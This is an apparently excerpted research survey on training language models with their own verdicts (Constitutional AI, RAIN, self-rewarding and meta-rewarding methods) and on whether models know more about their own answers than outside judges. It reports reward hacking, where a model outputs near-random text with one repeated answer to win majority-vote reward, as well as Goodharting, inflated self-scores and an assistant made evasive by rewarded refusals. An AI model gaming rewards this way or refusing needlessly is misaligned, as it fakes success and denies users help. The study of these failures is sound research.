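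Outside checks don't prevent the problem by themselves. The truthfulness reward relied on facts checked against Wikipedia, but training with it alone reduced recall on LongWiki from 0.661 to 0.369. Training with the checklist alone produced more facts but slightly lowered precision. Only the combined rewards raised precision and recall on both tests, because the model lost points for omitting known facts as well as for adding doubtful ones.

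Counting facts can also encourage padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a reward for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and made answers more detailed. But judges preferred these answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail raised precision and detail further but reduced this win rate to 36.9%, as the model added true but general statements. Combining the precision reward with one for relevance instead still raised precision by 23.1 points, and the win rate reached 54.4%.

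For short questions, saying less means declining to answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an answer that matches the key earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.1. A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so it does best to answer whenever p is above 10%. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, the average would be 2p − 1, and the model would do better to decline unless p was above 55%. The model has to learn when its chances are that low, but its answers are scored against the key. For long answers, the same paper uses a separate language model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge.

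## Alignment training: using the model's own verdicts on harm and quality

Developers cannot look up whether a reply is harmful, or whether a model could have given a more useful one, the way they can check a biography against Wikipedia. In alignment training, which aims to make models behave as people intend, they have mostly paid people to compare replies, and a project typically needs tens of thousands of comparisons. Several methods replace some of these human comparisons with the model's own verdicts.

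### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, aimed to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without asking people to label which replies were harmful. An earlier assistant had become evasive because human labelers rewarded replies such as "I can't answer that". The new method replaces those labels with a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary language. It starts with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, and that model will usually assist with harmful requests.

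In the critique stage, the model revises its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer under that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer. The program repeats the critique and revision up to four times, drawing a new principle each time.
4. The researchers fine-tune a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

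In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app it made up. In its critique, the model describes getting into the wifi as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and in its revision it advises the user against it.

A preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, rated the answers as less harmful but also less helpful after each revision. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For example, one critique of an answer about stealing from a grocery store was that the answer might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a less harmful version, small models did worse but large models did about as well, so most of the large models' improvement came from the instruction to rewrite the answer rather than from finding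 a specific fault.

In the comparison stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both, labelled (A) and (B), along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and picks one. The probabilities it assigns to the two replies become the training label, so if it gives (A) 0.8, the label for (A) is 0.8 rather than 1. Bai and colleagues found that these labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. They trained a new preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

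The feedback model was usually a base model rather than the assistant that wrote the replies, so this stage is self-evaluation only in a loose sense. In another version, the helpful assistant reasoned step by step before choosing between replies. Its reasoning pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the final model then gave more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best, which suggests that the assistant's choices were more useful than its stated confidence in them.

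Crowdworkers evaluated the models by holding conversations and choosing between two models' replies at each step. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. After the critique stage, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. After the comparison stage, it was less harmful than both assistants, without losing much helpfulness.

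That result doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do, because Bai and colleagues trained the human-labelled assistant to one standard and tested it by another. The older human labels had rewarded evasion, but the crowdworkers in the test had instructions to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones if both were equally harmless. A separate advantage of the method is that the principles were easier to update than the labels.

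A model provided the labels for harm, but people still provided all the labels for helpfulness. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Too much training against the new reward also made some models harsh towards users or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

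### Judging a reply while writing it

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, left the model's weights unchanged and used its verdicts to guide each reply as the model wrote it. The model proposes several continuations of a few tokens each. A program follows one of them and prompts the model to judge whether the reply so far is harmful or harmless. It does this twice, swapping the order of the options, scores each verdict as −1 for harmful or +1 for harmless, and averages the two scores. It then goes back and explores another continuation. After enough exploration, the program keeps the continuation it has visited most often and moves on to the next few tokens.

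To decide where to look next, the program picks the continuation with the highest value of

v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

where v is the average verdict on replies that begin this way, p is the probability the model gives to the continuation, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all the alternatives. The constant c, which was 2 in the experiments, controls how much the program favours paths it has rarely tried. Suppose one continuation has an average verdict of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 and 8 visits, and another has 0, 0.3 and 1 visit. Their values are about 0.53 and 0.90, so the program explores the second one, despite its lower verdict.

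The table shows what percentage of replies to sensitive questions GPT-4 rated harmless. For the third column, the model wrote 500 replies to each question and chose the best itself. The last column shows how often the model's own verdicts on harm agreed with GPT-4's.

| Model | One reply | Best of 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
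| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| Llama 1 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

The gain was largest for the 30-billion-parameter model, which was also a much better judge than the smaller models. Using verdicts during writing was more effective than using them to choose among finished replies, and it took far less time. On the larger models, RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation, while writing 500 replies to choose from takes 500 times as long. Ten people who had not worked on the project rated 89.5% of Llama 2 13B's replies harmless without RAIN and 96.6% with it, nearly the same gain as in GPT-4's ratings.

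The results for the 7-billion-parameter models are harder to explain. An accuracy of 52% is barely better than guessing if harmful and harmless replies are equally common, yet RAIN made about 5% more of the replies harmless. Li and colleagues argue that even a small advantage over guessing is useful. But using the same judge to choose among 500 finished replies brought almost no improvement, so some of RAIN's benefit may come from the search itself. Running RAIN with random verdicts would show how much of it does.

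RAIN also helped against attacks that add a string of text to a prompt to make the model comply with a harmful request. It cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B, but only from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B. The researchers didn't test attacks designed with RAIN in mind, which might succeed more often.

### Self-rewarding training

RAIN needs extra computation for every reply. Training on the verdicts moves that computation to the training stage, and developers can then repeat the process with the improved model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way at Meta in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that the usual reward model limits progress because developers train it once on human preferences and then freeze it. If one model both writes and judges, each round of training might improve both skills.

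The researchers first trained the model on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of judging. They then ran two rounds of self-rewarding training. In each round, the model wrote four replies to every new prompt and scored each reply three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair for training with DPO, which FactTune also uses. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

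The rubric awards up to five points, adding one at a time:

- The reply is relevant and gives some information.
- It addresses a substantial part of the question.
- It answers the basic elements in a useful way.
- It is direct, comprehensive and well organised, and clearly comes from an AI assistant.
- It suits the question perfectly and reflects expert knowledge.

None of the points is specifically for correctness, so a fluent but false reply could score highly unless the model noticed the error and judged the reply less useful or less expert because of it.

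The win rates and MT-Bench scores in the table come from GPT-4's judgments. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10. Agreement is how often the model ranks two replies the same way people did.

| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people | Reply length, relative to the start | MT-Bench | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 | 6.78 | 60.3% |
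| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 | 7.01 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 | 7.25 | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the replies also became more than twice as long. Judges tend to prefer longer replies, so length may account for some of the gain, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy in mathematics fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the training mainly helps the model use its existing knowledge.

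The researchers also compared replies to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred the later models by larger margins. This supports the ranking of the models, but the sample is small and the comparison doesn't separate quality from length.

Training on human-ranked examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs, and two rounds of self-rewarding then added 3.0 points. The test used replies written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model ranks its own replies. The verdicts also depended heavily on the rubric's wording. With a different five-point prompt, the model trained without judging examples agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

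The model produced its own training labels in each round, but the researchers also used other models. Llama 2's chat version, which had been trained on human preferences, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model during training to help the researchers decide when to stop and which version to keep.

### Training the judge as well

A judge that doesn't improve along with the writer may eventually be unable to tell better replies from worse ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta, therefore adds a third role. The model writes replies, judges them, and then compares pairs of its own judgements to decide which follows the rubric better. These comparisons train the model's judging, while the original scores still train its writing.

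The experiment used Llama 3 8B, a small open chat model that had already had some training on human-ranked examples of judging. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven replies to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every reply 11 times. For each prompt, the program selected the reply whose scores varied most and used it to train the model's judging. To limit the length of replies, the program preferred the shortest of the high-scoring replies and rejected the longest of the low-scoring ones.

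The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, with GPT-4 as the judge. Before the first round it was 25.5%.

| Round | Training the writing only | Training the judging too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding alone raised the win rate by 10.0 points, and training the judge added another 3.9. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final score was 27.3% without judge training and 29.1% with it. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

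It's also unclear how much the judging improved. When the final judges ranked pairs of replies from the original model, the one with judge training agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of pairs and the one without on 53.0%. But the test had only 170 pairs, and the original model had agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0%. In a second test, each judge picked its own best and worst replies, and the two agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often (64.5% and 64.4%). Agreement with human rankings rose in the early rounds, but the improvement didn't last.

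The judge's average score, however, rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The researchers had each version of the judge score replies from the original Llama 3 8B, so the increase came from a more generous judge and not from better replies.

The comparisons between judgements explain much of the inflation. The model preferred the judgement with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the one that came first 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second. These biases had little to do with the content of the judgements. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds and say that position bias prevented further progress.

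An outside judge isn't always better than the model itself. Scores from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, led to a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% for the model's own scores. The researchers suspect that Starling favoured long replies.

### Where the extra information could come from

A model that trains on its own verdicts gets no new facts, so the improvement needs an explanation. The usual argument has three premises:

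1. Judging an answer is easier than producing a good one.
2. The model's answers vary in quality, and its verdicts pick out the better ones. The selected answers are therefore better than its average answer.
3. Training on the selected answers teaches the model to give such answers the first time.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the second premise into a measurement called the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of the answers after the verdicts have filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and 60 answers are right. If its judge keeps 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 48 right and 16 wrong answers remain. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, so the gap is 15 points. The gap would be zero if the judge kept 80% of both the right and the wrong answers. It would also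 be zero for any judge if all 100 answers were the same.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so the researchers also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain. In the example, the relative gap is 15/40, or 37.5%.

They measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. The models judged their answers in several ways, such as estimating the probability that an answer was correct or reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10. For mathematics, the relative gap grew with the computation used in pretraining, provided the models reasoned before scoring. Many of the smallest models gained nothing from their own verdicts, even though they got some answers right.

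### When judging isn't easier

Sudoku seems to support the first premise, since checking a completed grid takes much less work than solving the puzzle. Song and colleagues gave four Qwen2 models 288 four-by-four puzzles.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of all answers | Gain from the model's own verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
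| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by filtering its answers, but the others gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text includes examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking a sudoku.

Factual questions are unfavourable for a different reason. If a model hasn't learned who won a prize, it has little basis for judging a proposed winner. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, all the reported gaps for Qwen2 were below one point. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering with its own verdicts changed this by at most 0.3 points.

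The small gap is compatible with the earlier evidence that P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones, because the gap compares answers to the same question, while that evidence covers a whole test. P(True) can be higher on easy questions than on hard ones, which raises its AUROC over the test, without showing which of several answers to a hard question is right. The gap is also compatible with the success of factuality training on biographies, because a model can leave a doubtful date out of a biography but has to name one when asked for it.

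The first premise is more plausible for harm, because recognising that a reply explains how to break into a network doesn't require checking whether the instructions work. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of replies that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Larger models chose the better reply more often, particularly when they reasoned first, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels. However, the test measures agreement with the researchers' own rankings. If a principle is vague or disputed, there may be no settled answer for the model to recognise.

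### Why repeated rounds run out

Song and colleagues tested the third premise by training Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K answers that the models themselves had approved. Accuracy rose, but the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the 72-billion-parameter model as in the 7-billion-parameter one.

For the two smaller models, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap could explain. The extra gain came because the models learned to write the final answer in the format that the marking program expected. In a study that reported only accuracy before and after training, this gain would look like better reasoning.

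The researchers also checked whether at least one of several answers to a question was correct. After training, this was more likely with few attempts but less likely with many. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time. In 50 independent attempts, it has about a 92% chance of being correct at least once. If the judge rejects the rare correct answer and training reduces its share to 1%, the chance drops to about 39%. This leaves fewer correct answers for later rounds of training.

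Requiring several kinds of judgement to agree can make the verdicts more useful. For Qwen2 72B, each of three judging methods gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that all three approved gave a gap of 3.7 points. The methods made partly different mistakes, even though they all used the same model.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the theory of repeated rounds using a simpler signal, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer. If one answer has a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, the first has the higher reward by ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of which is true. The model doesn't judge its answers in a separate step, so the first premise isn't relevant here. Training on this signal favours answers to which the model already gives high probability. This can help if those answers are mostly right, and the paper cites work in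 which the signal outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But results about this signal don't directly apply to a model that scores essays with a rubric.

### Collapse when a model trains on its own agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used agreement among a model's answers as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each mathematics problem 32 times. The most common final answer became the label, and every answer that matched it earned a reward of 1. If 20 of the 32 answers were 12, those 20 earned the reward even if the correct answer was 15. The researchers then updated the model and repeated the process with new problems.

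This worked well at first. On competition problems not used in training, the model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy rose just as quickly at first but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

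The model's reward for agreement jumped at about the same time as its accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was succeeding. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earned a high reward because identical answers always match the majority. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score highly without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

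Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same point on the other tests, so a small answer key was enough.
- They took all the majority labels from the original model before training, so the labels couldn't drift as the model changed. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with constantly updated labels.
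- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented reward hacking over three passes through the data, and accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on the correct answers to the full set.

Using fixed labels doesn't require an answer key, and neither does selecting easy problems if difficulty is measured by agreement. But the researchers could confirm that these remedies worked only by checking the models on problems with known answers. A developer without such problems couldn't tell a stable training run from one about to collapse.

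Training on a very small set didn't cause the same loss of accuracy. When the model was trained and tested on the same 30 problems from a mathematics competition, it soon gave one consistent answer to each. All the rewards were then equal, so the model had nothing left to learn from them, and the improvement over an ordinary majority vote was modest.

The success of fixed labels weakens Yuan and colleagues' case for a judge that changes along with the writer. Updating the judge can help if its judgement improves, but it also lets the judge's errors change in ways that earn more reward. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, more cautiously tests the reward on counterexamples before use, checks each repair against earlier cases, and then freezes the reward during use.

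### What a better model shows about its judgement

A judge doesn't have to be very reliable to train a better model. Suppose it picks the better of two replies 55% of the time. Of 4,000 training pairs, it will label about 2,200 correctly and 1,800 incorrectly. If the mistakes are random, they largely cancel out, and the training still favours better replies. The model's improvement would show that the verdicts were better than chance on average, but a user who relied on a single verdict would still have a 45% chance of being misled.

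Systematic mistakes don't cancel out. If the judge prefers the longer of two equally good replies, every round of training pushes the model towards longer replies. A test that uses GPT-4 as the evaluator may miss the problem if GPT-4 has the same preference. A judge's general preference for its own writing matters less here, because all the candidates come from the same model.

A higher score can also come from the expected answer format, human-ranked examples or another model's choice of when to stop, rather than from the verdicts. As with factuality training, a second model trained on random verdicts would help isolate the effect of the real ones, especially if people compared the two models' replies at similar lengths. Researchers could also directly measure how well the model judges its own outputs.

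A lack of improvement also doesn't prove that the judge is bad, because a perfect judge can't help if every candidate answer is wrong in the same way, and useful verdicts may have no effect if the training fails to teach them to the model.

Finally, a model that judges its own answers well may not have any special insight into them. When Song and colleagues had models judge one another's answers, more capable judges produced larger gaps, while answers from more capable models were harder to judge. This suggests that another strong model could judge the answers as well, and often better.

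## Does a model know more about its own answers than another model does?

A model may be able to evaluate its own answers well without self-knowledge. Researchers check this with a swap test, in which the model that wrote a set of answers and another model both predict which are right. If the two do equally well, they may both be relying on information available to either, such as how hard the questions are. If the model that wrote the answers does better, it may have privileged knowledge, or it may simply be the better judge. Running the test in both directions helps to separate these explanations, because a better judge should do better on both models' answers, while privileged knowledge should help each model with its own.

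### Two models trained on different text

Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design. Model A was trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, for trivia questions, based on its own record of right and wrong answers.

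The models got many of the same questions right, so the researchers looked at the questions that only one of them got right. There were 650 for A and 826 for B.

| Model that got the questions right | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

In each row, the model that got the questions right had the higher average P(IK), by 0.054 in one row and 0.069 in the other. General difficulty can't explain this, because both models answered the same questions. But the differences are small, and each model's average was below 0.5 even on the questions it alone got right.

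The differences could also come from the training records. If A were good at sports questions and B at opera, each model would learn its own strength from its record, but any other model trained on that record would learn it too. The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's record. The table shows the AUROC.

| Model making the prediction | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
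|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own success better than A predicted B's, but A predicted its own success no better than B did. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging". One possible explanation is that B was slightly better at prediction in general. If B had a general lead of 0.013, and each model also had an advantage of 0.013 on its own record, the two effects would cancel out for A's record and add up to 0.026 for B's, as in the table. With only two models, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

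### A stronger model as the judge

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the test on two much larger open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. Both models answered MMLU questions in their own words, and another model marked the answers against the key. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own answers and the other model's answers were correct. In one condition the fine-tuned model saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the answer.

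| Judge | Model judged | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUROC | Answer shown: accuracy | Answer shown: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When the judges could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. A judge that knows the right answer can mark any model's work. The same pattern appeared within the Gemma 3 family, where the 4-billion-parameter model judged 68.7% of its own answers correctly and the 27-billion-parameter model judged 83.1% of those same answers correctly.

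Hiding the answer makes the comparison fairer, because the judge can't check an answer it hasn't seen. In this condition the two judges had almost the same accuracy, but a program that always predicted success would score about as well, so AUROC is more informative. Qwen's AUROC was higher on both sets of answers, by 0.031 on its own and by 0.006 on Llama's. The larger lead on its own answers could reflect a little privileged knowledge, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

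Fine-tuning might also have hidden some self-knowledge, so the researchers tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with an AUROC ranging from 0.794 for its own answers to 0.844. The other four models all judged Mistral 7B's answers better than Mistral 7B did.

### Learning from many models' records

If judging an answer doesn't require inside knowledge of the model that gave it, one predictor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained a general predictor by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on marked answers from eight models, with the name of the model in each prompt. They also trained eight specialists, each on the answers of a single model. On MMLU, the general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for the specialists. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's success better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers (0.867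 against 0.835). The general predictor had eight times as many examples as each specialist, but giving the specialists more training time didn't close the gap.

The researchers removed parts of the input to find out what the predictors had learned. Given only the question, the general predictor was about two points more accurate than a specialist, partly because different models do badly on the same subjects. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised the general predictor's accuracy by seven points and the specialist's by four. The letter lets a predictor compare the answer with its own knowledge of the subject, and training on many models' answers seems to make it better at this.

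Showing the full response helped further, since wording can reveal doubt. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" may deserve less trust than "4". The general predictor also used what it had learned about particular models. When the researchers removed the models' names and showed it only the chosen letter, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%.

The general predictor also worked on models that were not in its training data, but it adapted less well to new kinds of question. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a specialist trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 and 0.895), but its calibration error was much higher (0.105 against 0.023). Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

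### Questions on which the models disagree

A model may have privileged knowledge of its own answers even if another model judges them equally well over a whole test. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that models succeed and fail on so many of the same questions that averaging can hide a real advantage.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, and trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. To predict Llama's success, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's own activations and others on activations from Qwen, Gemma or an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning.

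Over the full tests, probes on a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than probes on another model's activations. Gemma's activations were the best predictor of its own success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so they may simply have represented the questions better.

On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's activations perfectly indicated whether Gemma would answer a factual question correctly, a probe could use them to predict Llama's success with about 80% accuracy, without any information about Llama. A probe on Llama's own activations might do no better if they indicated Llama's success imperfectly. A tie between the two probes could therefore mean that neither model has a private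 signal or that both do.

To separate these cases, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a signal that perfectly predicted Gemma's success would always be wrong about Llama's. They still trained the probes on all the questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict Llama's success by reversing Gemma's signal.

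With this restriction, the probe on a model's own activations beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, and every difference was statistically significant. It had no advantage in mathematics.

The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, but this isn't a difference of five points in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

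(own − outside) / (1 − outside)

If the outside probe scores 0.500 and the model's own probe scores 0.525, the advantage is 5%. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as another outside source, the differences in AUROC for the three original models were 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were significant. These differences are averages over the network's layers. At the best layer, they were 0.030 to 0.081.

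The scores themselves were low. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 and an advantage of 6.8% imply that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and the probe using Gemma's own activations scored about 0.53, which is little better than guessing.

The restricted set is harder to predict because it leaves out the clearest cases. Most models can name the capital of France, and few can name the mayor of a small village in 1950. A probe can score well on a full test by separating these easy and hard questions, but the restricted set excludes them because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Many of the remaining questions are near the limit of what the models can answer, where small differences can decide whether an answer is right. A probe that has learned only how hard a question is for models in general can't predict which of the two models answered correctly.

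The restriction also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal of the outside model's own success now misleads it. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from this misleading signal rather than from extra information in the judged model's own activations. That would still be evidence of a private signal in the outside model, but the gap would overstate the private signal in the judged model. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone can't explain the gap, because the outside probes lost much more accuracy than the models' own probes, but the misleading signal could also produce that pattern.

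The contrast between facts and mathematics plausibly arises because remembering a fact depends on what a model happened to learn, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as would be expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. The result for MATH is fairly secure, with more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models, but the GSM1K result is less so, with only 142 to 216.

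Much of the probes' performance seems to have come from familiarity with the people, places and topics in the questions. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance.

### What a correctness probe reads

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activations from after the model had answered. They found the strongest signal of correctness at the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, a probe at these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.74 and 0.60 for the better of two versions of P(True).

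The model also answered each question 30 times, and the probe chose one of the answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. In one such group, it usually repeated the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Ordinary answers and majority votes were bound to do badly in this group, so large gains were possible. Even so, the activations contained information about which answer was right that the model's usual choice didn't reflect. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an internal score ranked a correct answer above the wrong ones, yet the model almost never produced it, even when sampled many times.

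Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, suggest that a probe can be accurate without detecting a model's self-knowledge. It may learn that the model is good at science and bad at history, or that yes/no questions are easy to get right by guessing. It can also learn mistakes in the answer key. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the valid answer "mathematics" may be marked wrong.

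To measure the effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues used a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder saw only the question. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it had an AUROC of 0.826, while a probe on Llama's own activations had 0.888. When the training and test questions covered different subjects, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. The probe did much worse without the shortcut, but its lead over the encoder doubled from about 0.06 to 0.13.

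That lead may not come from privileged knowledge, because an 8-billion-parameter model also understands questions better than a tiny encoder does. *Masked by Consensus* ran a stricter test by comparing models of similar size, and the lead mostly disappeared on full test sets.

Shortcuts in the question can't explain Orgad and colleagues' results with repeated answers, because all 30 answers were to the same question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also found that 202 surface features were nearly useless for predicting whether a model would endorse its first answer or change it (AUROC 0.564 for both). But neither result comes from comparing the model with an outside judge that sees the same answers, so another model might also have picked out the right one.

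A probe trained on right and wrong answers may detect the model's own verdict rather than correctness, because a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two in four models with up to 14 billion parameters by comparing right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. For example, one model answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and gave an 86% probability that this was correct.

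Lu trained simple probes on mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, and then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. The signal that carried over to the new subject therefore matched the model's approval more closely than it matched truth. Lu selected cases where the model was confident in its verdict, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the two conflict in ordinary use. Within a single task, probes can probably find more than the model's verdict, because Orgad and colleagues' probes were much more accurate than P(True).

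### From activations to reports

A developer with access to a model's activations can use a probe instead of asking the model, as MeCo does to decide when the model should use a tool. But researchers train the probe separately, usually with an answer key, so its success doesn't show that the model can report the same information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares probing with sentiment analysis. A program can tell from a model's activations whether a review is positive, but nobody concludes from this that the model is examining its own internal states.

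A later study revisited an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. Given some labelled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence, which looked like introspection. However, the groups largely followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical, so the model could have worked out the labels from the text alone.

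Singh and colleagues kept the sentences but trained the probe on shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched the sentences' meanings. Anyone with the activations could still calculate each sentence's group exactly, but the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Information can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations even when the model can't report it, at least from examples in a prompt.

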